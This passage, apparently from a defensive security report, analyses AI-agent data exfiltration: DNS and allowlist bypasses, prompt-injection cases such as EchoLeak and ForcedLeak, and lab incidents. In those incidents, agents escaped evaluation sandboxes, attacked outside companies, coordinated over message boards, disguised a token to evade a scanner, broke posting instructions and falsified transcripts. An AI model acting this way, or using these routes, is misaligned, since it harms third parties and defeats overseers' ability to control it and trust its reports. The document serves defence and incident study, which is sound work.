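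The vendor set out these limits. In Amazon's cloud, the security company OFFENSAI measured the delay in 2025 and found that deleted access keys kept working for about four seconds while the change spread through Amazon's systems. An intruder's script could use that time to create a replacement key.

| Delay before access ends | Data out at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 5 MB, or 5,000 customer records |
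| 15 minutes | 1.1 GB, more than the whole customer table |
| 75 minutes | 5.6 GB, more than the whole customer table |

Since the table can be stolen in 80 seconds, a breaker that relies on revoking tokens may act too late even if the alarm is instant. It should first cut the session's outbound traffic at the company's own proxy, then revoke the credentials. The order matters less if the thief already has a copy of the key on an outside machine, because the company's proxy can't block that machine's connection to the cloud provider.

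### How many harmless sessions a breaker would stop

Breach reports don't count the harmless work that defences interrupt, so the best evidence on wrongful shutdowns comes from alert data. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre, where staff received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. An automatic shutdown on every alert would have interrupted at least about 12,000 legitimate activities a day.

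No operator would accept that, so analysts add exceptions for harmless cases, such as a backup program that reads the whole disk. Each exception reduces false alarms but also gives intruders a way to avoid detection. An intruder can exploit an exception for a file name just by giving a malicious program that name, while exploiting one for a protected system folder first requires permission to write there. *The Exclusion Ratchet* also cites researchers who evaded nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a live company network. An agent that can read the company's rule files could look for such exceptions itself, so the support agent's sandbox should block access to those files.

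## Security researchers' tests of deployed products

Security researchers look for ways to get data out of a product before a thief uses them, and report what they find to the vendor, whereas breach reports cover thefts that somebody has discovered. A successful demonstration shows that a route existed in one product on one date, but not how often anyone used it. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so the published cases can't show what share of products would pass the same test. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell security products.

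Most of these demonstrations assume that the attacker has already got a hidden instruction or some code into the product, and test whether data can then leave.

### Sandboxes that left DNS open

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for customers' agents. AWS advertised its "Sandbox" mode as "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust found that direct connections from the sandbox failed but DNS lookups still reached outside servers. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes how the researchers used these lookups to send commands in and carry test files out, including customer records and access keys, while the sandbox continued to report no network access.

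Each lookup carried at most 60 characters, which encoded 45 bytes of data. The support company's access key would fit in one lookup, while its customer table would need about 2.2 million. Paxson and colleagues' alarm, set at 4 kB a day for each domain, would go off after roughly 90 lookups, so it could catch theft of the table but not of the key.

How much data an attacker could steal also depended on the permissions the customer gave the sandbox. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every file store in the customer's account and every secret in its password store.

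AWS deployed a fix in November 2025 but withdrew it the same month. In December it decided to change its documentation instead of fixing the problem. It said the service was operating as expected, because the sandbox needs DNS to reach Amazon's storage service, S3. In the new documentation, AWS promised only "limited external network access" and directed customers who needed full isolation to another mode, which takes more work to set up. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April, 226 days after the first report.

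In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the chief executive of the security company Acalvio argues that the case shows that perimeter controls are insufficient against agents that run code. That argument is weaker now that AWS has closed the gap in its perimeter.

ChatGPT's code environment had the same gap. It could not open connections to the internet but could still look up domain names, as Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains. OpenAI had restricted the other obvious routes. Web search would not carry private chat content out in a web address, and custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, had to show the user the destination and the data before sending anything to an outside service. But ChatGPT did not treat a domain name lookup as an outside transfer, so the user saw no warning or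 request for approval.

The researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT's answer was no. A model's answers about what it sent therefore can't replace a network log. The assessment was also new text, so a DLP filter that looks for passages from the uploaded document could have missed it.

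OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem on its own. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### Flaws in how a filter checks a connection

Claude Code's sandbox checks outbound connections against a list of permitted hosts. The researcher Aonan Guan found that this check could be bypassed with a null byte, an invisible character that some software treats as the end of a piece of text. If the filter and the program making the connection read the host name as ending in different places, the filter can allow one host while the program connects to another. According to the security vendor Penligent, code in the sandbox could reach hosts that the user's rules should have blocked. Guan says version 2.1.90 fixed the flaw, while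 Anthropic says 2.1.88 did, so by either account versions from 2.1.90 onward include the fix.

The flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running untrusted code, is harder to classify. Vercel runs its firewall outside the virtual machine, where the agent's code cannot change it. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the firewall filters by host name and usually does not decrypt the traffic. It filters DNS lookups by the same rules, which closes the gap that BeyondTrust and Check Point found elsewhere.

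In August 2026, Vercel also offered outsiders up to $1 million in total for ways to break out of the sandbox, including ways to defeat the firewall, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. Vercel's chief technology officer had already asked an openly available model to escape, and the model failed.

Two months later, the security start-up AIR announced that it had found a route out of the sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes the demonstration. Code in the sandbox sends a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. When that server processes the certificate, it contacts a second server that the attacker controls, and this contact carries the stolen data to the attacker. The sandbox never connects to the attacker's server, so its connections all look legitimate.

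AIR calls this a flaw in network filtering, but it also fits the description of a transitive path, because the approved server makes the forbidden connection. The distinction affects who can fix it, since Vercel does not control how other companies' servers handle certificates. Vercel's firewall can act as a decrypting proxy for domains that the operator selects, which might keep the certificate from getting through. Smalley's report does not mention testing this.

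AIR said Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account of its position comes from AIR. As of 13 October 2026, the report mentions no patch. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the route but could not rule it out. The flaw appeared to be old.

### Permitted destinations

In three cases from 2025, the filter correctly applied its list and the data still reached the attacker through a permitted destination.

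Aim Security disclosed the first, EchoLeak, in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's e-mail and documents. An outsider could send the user an e-mail with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that e-mail to answer a question, it could place private data in the address of an image, and the user's browser would send the data out by loading the image, without a click. Microsoft already filtered incoming text for injected instructions, removed outside links from answers, and limited the hosts from which the browser could load images. The researchers got past all three defenses. The host limit failed because it allowed Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

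ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, did not need such a relay. Companies use Agentforce to build agents that work with their customer records. The security company Noma put hidden instructions into a web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent also followed the hidden instructions and sent customer data to a domain on Salesforce's allowlist. Salesforce no longer controlled that domain because its registration had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025).

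A domain on the allowlist could now have a new owner, even though its entry had not changed. An operator can prevent this by checking who owns each listed domain and when its registration expires, which requires no AI-specific controls.

Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and deployed its fix on 8 September, 42 days later, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. It regained control of the domain, according to the news site Salesforce Ben, and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output. This list needs the same upkeep as the old one. In a statement quoted in Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, the company claimed only that agents could no longer send output to untrusted addresses, and called prompt injection a "complex and evolving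 area".

The third case is an attack that uploads data through Anthropic's own API. It reached Cowork in 2026 but started in Claude's chat service, whose code sandbox the researcher Johann Rehberger examined in October 2025. The sandbox's default network setting was "package managers only", but the list of permitted hosts also included Anthropic's API. *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's report for Embrace The Red, describes how a malicious document could make Claude upload a user's past conversation to an attacker's Anthropic account. The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time, until he reworked them. Each upload could hold 30 MB, so four could hold the support company's customer table.

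Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Five days later it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Its documentation already warned of this kind of theft and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. This left the user responsible for stopping a theft in progress, but a 30 MB upload takes 24 seconds at 10 Mbit/s, so a user who looks away for half a minute could miss it.

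In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview, the security company PromptArmor showed that the route worked there too. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user gives Cowork a folder of property documents and a file with instructions in text too small and pale to see. Cowork then uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the route also worked in a separate test with Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injection. Anthropic had told users to look out for suspicious actions. Willison considered this advice unfair to people who do not program.

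The token-checking proxy that Anthropic described in May 2026 closes this route in Cowork. Other listed hosts need their own checks. The security company Pluto Security reports that the standard list for business customers includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files. The company also found that web search bypasses all three of Cowork's network controls, so the search tool itself must prevent private data from going out in a query.

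### Approvals that came too late or lasted too long

Some products ask the user to approve a project or an add-on before it can do anything risky. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project that contained a settings file written by an attacker. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran a command from them before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings.

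Docker Sandboxes had the opposite problem, an approval that still applied after the approved item had changed. Like Deno's sandboxes, the product keeps access keys outside the sandbox and has a proxy add them to outgoing requests. Developers can install agent kits, ready-made configurations from third parties. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs found that a kit could change after approval and have the proxy send the real key to a host the developer had never approved. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes this as a way for a malicious kit to steal keys for services such as Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

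Keeping a key outside the sandbox and a placeholder inside it therefore offers little protection if the agent's own configuration can change the rule that decides which hosts receive the key. The flaw affected connections to 13 services. The researcher demonstrated it with a test key, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Docker's version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026, enforces the approved destinations, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*.

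### Labels that Copilot did not respect

In February 2026, the news site BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot had been summarising e-mails labelled confidential, even though companies had set a DLP policy to keep Copilot from processing them. A programming error made Copilot's chat feature read these e-mails if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folders. Microsoft had known of the problem since January and began to roll out a fix in February.

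Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. If so, this was not exfiltration, since users received summaries of messages in their own mailboxes. But the studies of information-flow control did not measure this type of error, in which the labels and policy were correct but the software applied them only in some folders. An operator can test for it by placing a labelled dummy message in every folder and asking the assistant about each one.

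### Structural fixes and what they leave open

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a broader rule for links that an agent opens on its own. The agent may load an address automatically only if a separate web index, which has no access to users' conversations, already lists that exact address as public. Otherwise, OpenAI shows the user a warning or has the agent look for another source. If a hijacked agent adds a customer's record to a collector.example address, the resulting address won't be in the index, so the rule blocks the automatic request. This is stricter than a list of trusted hosts because it also covers invented addresses on well-known sites.

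An agent following the rule can still leak data through its choice between public pages if the thief can see which page it loads each time. OpenAI warns that a public address can still lead to a page with false or manipulative content.

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced in February 2026, goes further. It limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and it turns off some features that OpenAI cannot make safe enough. Site owners no longer see ChatGPT's visits, so its choice of pages cannot leak data to them either. But a support agent under the same rule could not look up a parcel's current location. OpenAI offers the mode as an option for high-risk people and organisations and says most users do not need it.

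These measures limit what an agent can send even after it has been hijacked. Vendors also train their models to resist prompt injection. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic concedes that protection in the model will never be fully effective, so it also restricts the environment the model runs in.

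### Which controls failed

Egress controls failed in eight of the ten cases below, if Docker's rule about where keys may go is counted as an egress control. This partly reflects what researchers look for. They can publish a new way out of a sandbox and may receive a bounty for it, which is usually not true of a slow alarm.

No report describes monitoring raising an alarm or an automatic breaker stopping a transfer. The demonstrations are weak evidence about those controls, because the researchers generally used their own accounts and small amounts of test data, and were testing whether data could leave rather than whether anyone would notice. Still, in several cases there was little for a monitor to find. Anthropic says that after a hijacked agent steals data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. "No evidence of exploitation" is therefore less reassuring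 when the route is a permitted destination than when it is DNS, where unusual lookups can leave a trace.

| Product | Control that failed | Assumption that failed | Latest reported status | Alarm or automatic stop reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Code Interpreter | Egress | Lookups are harmless | Closed April 2026 | None; the sandbox reported no network access |
| ChatGPT code environment | Egress | Lookups are harmless | Closed February 2026 | None; the user saw no warning |
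| Claude Code sandbox | Egress | All parts of the software read a host name alike | Fixed in 2.1.88 or 2.1.90 | None |
| Vercel Sandbox | Egress | An approved server contacts nobody else | No patch reported by 13 October 2026 | None; all direct connections looked legitimate |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Egress, after the injection filter | Microsoft's own services are safe destinations | Fixed 2025 | None |
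| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | Egress | A listed domain keeps its owner | Fixed September 2025 | None |
| Claude's code sandbox and Cowork | Egress | Anthropic's API leads only to the user's account | Fixed in Cowork by May 2026 | None; users had to watch for themselves |
| Docker Sandboxes | Egress rule for keys | An approved kit stays the same | Fixed November 2026 | None |
| Claude Code at startup | User approval | Nothing runs before the user agrees | Fixed | None |
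| Microsoft 365 Copilot (labels) | Classification | The software checks labels in every folder | Fix began February 2026 | None |

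## Incident reports from AI laboratories

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported several cases in which their agents reached external systems during training, testing or internal use. The agents were working on tasks from staff, usually with some of the safeguards used for customers switched off, and no attacker had planted instructions for them. Unlike the researchers' demonstrations, these reports describe alarms that went off and how people responded.

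### A permitted package service

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a hacking test of 898 tasks. Each task asks an agent to turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. In July, OpenAI ran the test on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers outside their sandbox, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

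According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the sandboxes had no direct internet access, and this restriction held. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, but outbound controls blocked the attempt. However, agents could reach the internet indirectly, because flaws in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package service, let them send requests through it.

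OpenAI had tried to close the path a few days earlier. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the service, and responders then found that someone had gained administrator rights in it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable, and removed a credential that many workloads had shared. The new version came online on 6 July, and three early attempts to get out through it failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached an outside website. The repair had removed particular flaws but left the service able to contact the internet. OpenAI blocked the agents' access to the service on 20 July and later removed the service from that environment.

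At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset page. Because the archive was encrypted, a data loss prevention (DLP) filter would have had no readable text to match. Another file, of 731 MB, was transferred from an outside server into OpenAI's environment through the package service. A filter on OpenAI's outbound content would not have examined that file, because it was incoming data.

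OpenAI also lost a secret of its own during one run, when agents sent out the key that the package service uses to sign administrators' access tokens. Like the support company's access key, it was far too small for a volume limit to delay. OpenAI's report describes no check on the content of outbound traffic at the time. It lists exfiltration detection and volume detection among its changes to controls.

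### Warnings before the stop

An agent first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and an agent using the service as a message board. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the run's agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

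The alarm was true and the responders had found its cause, so base rates don't explain this failure, and a more accurate detector would have told them little more. They apparently had no rule that made such a finding a reason to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related problem with the company's training environments. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

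Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual requests from accounts associated with the package service finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluations. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July.

| From | To | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
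| First internet access through the package service, 26 May, 18:24 | Responders begin to stop the runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 54 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Responders begin to stop the runs | 22 days |
| Internet access regained, 8 July, 00:06 | First secrets read at Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | 3.2 days |
| First secrets read at Hugging Face | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8.3 days |
| Alert | Responders begin to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

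The agents returned to the internet on 8 July and were stopped 11.7 days later. With the same delay, the support company could lose all of its model weights if the data left at 10 Mbit/s, and about an eighth of them at 1 Mbit/s.

Agents also did damage in the hours after the alert. At 14:43, they stole access tokens and read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59, they controlled the machine that hosted the package service. At 10 Mbit/s, a thief could take 25 GB in 5 hours and 34 minutes, or 2.5% of the support company's weights.

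On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found the stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache, and used it to give themselves administrator access. Killing the earlier agents' sessions would not have prevented this unless OpenAI had also replaced the key.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Fortune (2026) reports that the investigators think OpenAI probably shut down the evaluations for these agents without realising what they were doing, which would mean that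 the stop that helped Hugging Face most was accidental.

The message board also weakens any monitor that checks each session separately. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others, who could use them in separate runs, so each session contained only part of the attack. Before the rebuild, many workloads shared one credential for the package service, so the account name in its log did not identify which agent had made a request.

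### OpenAI's new controls and the 30-minute rule

Under the network changes that OpenAI describes, high-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. An agent that takes over a shared service therefore still has to get past the barrier around the cluster. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through other systems, although some may use a service that supplies stored copies of web content.

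OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits. On 19 July, agents created public load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers, and these may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. OpenAI monitors approved connections for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual traffic volumes. This monitoring covers a gap in the old design, because the agents had left through a service they were allowed to contact.

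OpenAI has also extended its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning before it acts, as well as its actions. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

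On 19 July, a pause on this schedule would have come by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would also have changed the decision of 27 June if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. But both alerts came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors. A framework that also sets escalation triggers for security signals was still in development in August.

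Under the rule, people make the decision and have up to an hour to do so, 30 minutes for notification and 30 minutes for investigation. At 10 Mbit/s, a response within an hour is fast enough to protect the support company's weights but not its customer table.

When it published its report, OpenAI did not yet have fully autonomous shutdown, which it called an "end goal" for severe problems. It was working on infrastructure to terminate an evaluation if nobody answered a page, and on tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. Events in July had shown the need for such tools, because staff cannot pause a model within 30 minutes if they don't know everywhere it is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads on the research model's family by 23 July, four days after the alert, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

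### Test environments with open internet access

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and reports three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All three happened in test environments from Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online with no egress control, so the models did not need to escape.

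In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI. It was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the package sent that company's credentials to a collection point Claude had set up. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

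The earliest of these incidents happened in April, at least 12 weeks before Anthropic found them. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time to stop them partway.

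A later assessment by Anthropic adds a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic discovered it in August. The first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs while collecting transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. These were too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts. The result depends on how well Claude recognised an attack by another Claude model.

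OpenAI's models had the same problem in Irregular's tests. One attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July.

#### Anthropic's new rules

As part of its response, Anthropic had deployed a classifier by the end of August to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier automatically blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because it acts before the tool call, it stops any action it recognises almost without delay. A modified version runs in higher-risk training environments. Anthropic does not give the classifier's false-positive rate.

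Anthropic also asked outside partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox.
- Before each evaluation, the partner verifies this configuration. It also has the model try to escape under close supervision, and checks that the task has a solution.
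- The prompt states which systems are in scope and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and ends the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

Unlike an instruction, an incorrect claim about the environment can give a model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The API connection still needs a proxy like the one Anthropic added to Cowork, which rejects other accounts' keys.

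Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents afterwards. The new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, and the cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents first reported. Auto mode's check would have blocked two of them. A new monitor that reviews chains of thought after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

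That miss is a reason to keep monitors that do not depend on the agent's self-reports. A network log would have recorded a connection to the real PyPI regardless of what Mythos 5 had concluded, and an egress proxy would have blocked it.

### A data-transfer alarm that led to a quick stop

In one case, an alarm about unusual data transfers led to a prompt stop. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began a cyber evaluation on 25 July and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but nobody had explicitly told them what they could use the internet for.

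On 28 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. It identified 19 events that went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that the other laboratory's agent had left in public view. Anthropic separately reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in UK AISI's testing.

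The hour compares well with the five and a half hours OpenAI took to begin stopping its own runs on 19 July. But the alarm came three days after the evaluation started, and OpenAI's account leaves out when the transfers began and how much data they carried.

### A pull request, an altered token and a public wiki

Three smaller cases at OpenAI involved agents that worked around a restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of them, both involving a research model that could work for very long periods. In the first, the model had found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted the results on GitHub.

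OpenAI quickly closed the submission, known as a pull request, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The information was harmless, but the case fits the definition of exfiltration. It also shows that stopping a leak achieves little once outsiders have read the data.

In the second case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, and the model altered the token's form to get it past the scanner. OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring it, the company added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it, because each step may look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though the company does not publish the numbers. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately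 conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

In the remaining case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a message board, although their web access was supposed to be read-only. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that some posts discussed ways around sandbox restrictions. After the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. An agent mentioned the deletions on 19 June, eight days before the port-sweep alert at OpenAI.

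OpenAI, which calls the incident misalignment, confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. According to Nolan (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity on the wiki for weeks.

The table shows how each control performed. "None reported" means that the published accounts mention no such control at the relevant point.

| Case | Egress controls | Classification | Monitoring | Stopping |
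|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Failed; the package service relayed requests | None reported | Fired on 27 June, but staff let the run continue; fired again on 19 July | Manual; began 5 hours 34 minutes after the second alert |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Absent because of a misconfiguration | None reported | No effective live monitoring | Absent; one model stopped by itself |
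| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Absent because of a misconfiguration | None reported | None reported | Irregular paused the tests afterwards |
| UK AISI's evaluation | Absent by design | None reported | Fired and led to action | Contained within about an hour |
| OpenAI's pull request | Failed; the model found a flaw in the sandbox | None reported | Staff noticed during monitored use | Too late to recall the data |
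| OpenAI's altered token | Not at issue | Fired, then failed once the token had changed form | Staff noticed during monitored use | OpenAI paused access afterwards |
| OpenAI's agents on the wiki | Failed; agents could write through read access | None reported | Employees reportedly knew for weeks | None reported |

### How much the reports can prove

Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose controls failed, and they decide which incidents to publish and when. The wiki case shows that an incident can stay private until a journalist finds it. Companies can also get early accounts wrong in good faith. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, and said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation and now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness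 and a biased reading of the evidence.

Outside investigators have checked only part of the record. METR had staff at OpenAI for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR did not examine the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned remedies, and it did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. The times of the alert and the stop on 19 July therefore rest on OpenAI's account, although OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike helped it validate key findings.

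The transcripts are not fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the falsification it saw was small in scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs. Either way, an operator who needs to know what left the network should keep a record that the agent cannot write to.

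METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active in such incidents and whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

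OpenAI says its production filters for dangerous cyber activity would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is little evidence that the filters would have detected the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym requires working attacks, so a filter that flags them would also stop an agent that never left its sandbox, which is why OpenAI switches the filter off for such tests.

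In the auto-review mode of OpenAI's coding agent, a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run. It also found that its production instructions and surrounding software could reduce attempts to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate in the research setup. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

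These tests were on a known incident, and OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to improve its chain-of-thought monitors' detection of this type of behaviour. OpenAI gives no false-positive rates. METR reports that tens of thousands of agents took part in the ExploitGym experiments, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would have produced hundreds of false alarms, each of which might have led to a pause. Paging staff a day in advance would have helped only if they had then stopped the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

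The incidents also don't show how often a customer's agent will overstep, because the tests rewarded persistence in breaking into systems, some tasks had no solution, and OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. A support agent that answers questions about deliveries has much less reason to look for a way out.

The failures outside the models are easier to generalise to other companies. Irregular's machines were online by mistake, OpenAI's package service had wider access than the sandboxes it served, and its on-call staff let a run continue after a real alarm. Turning on a cyber classifier would not have corrected any of these failures, which could also happen at a company that has never run a hacking test.
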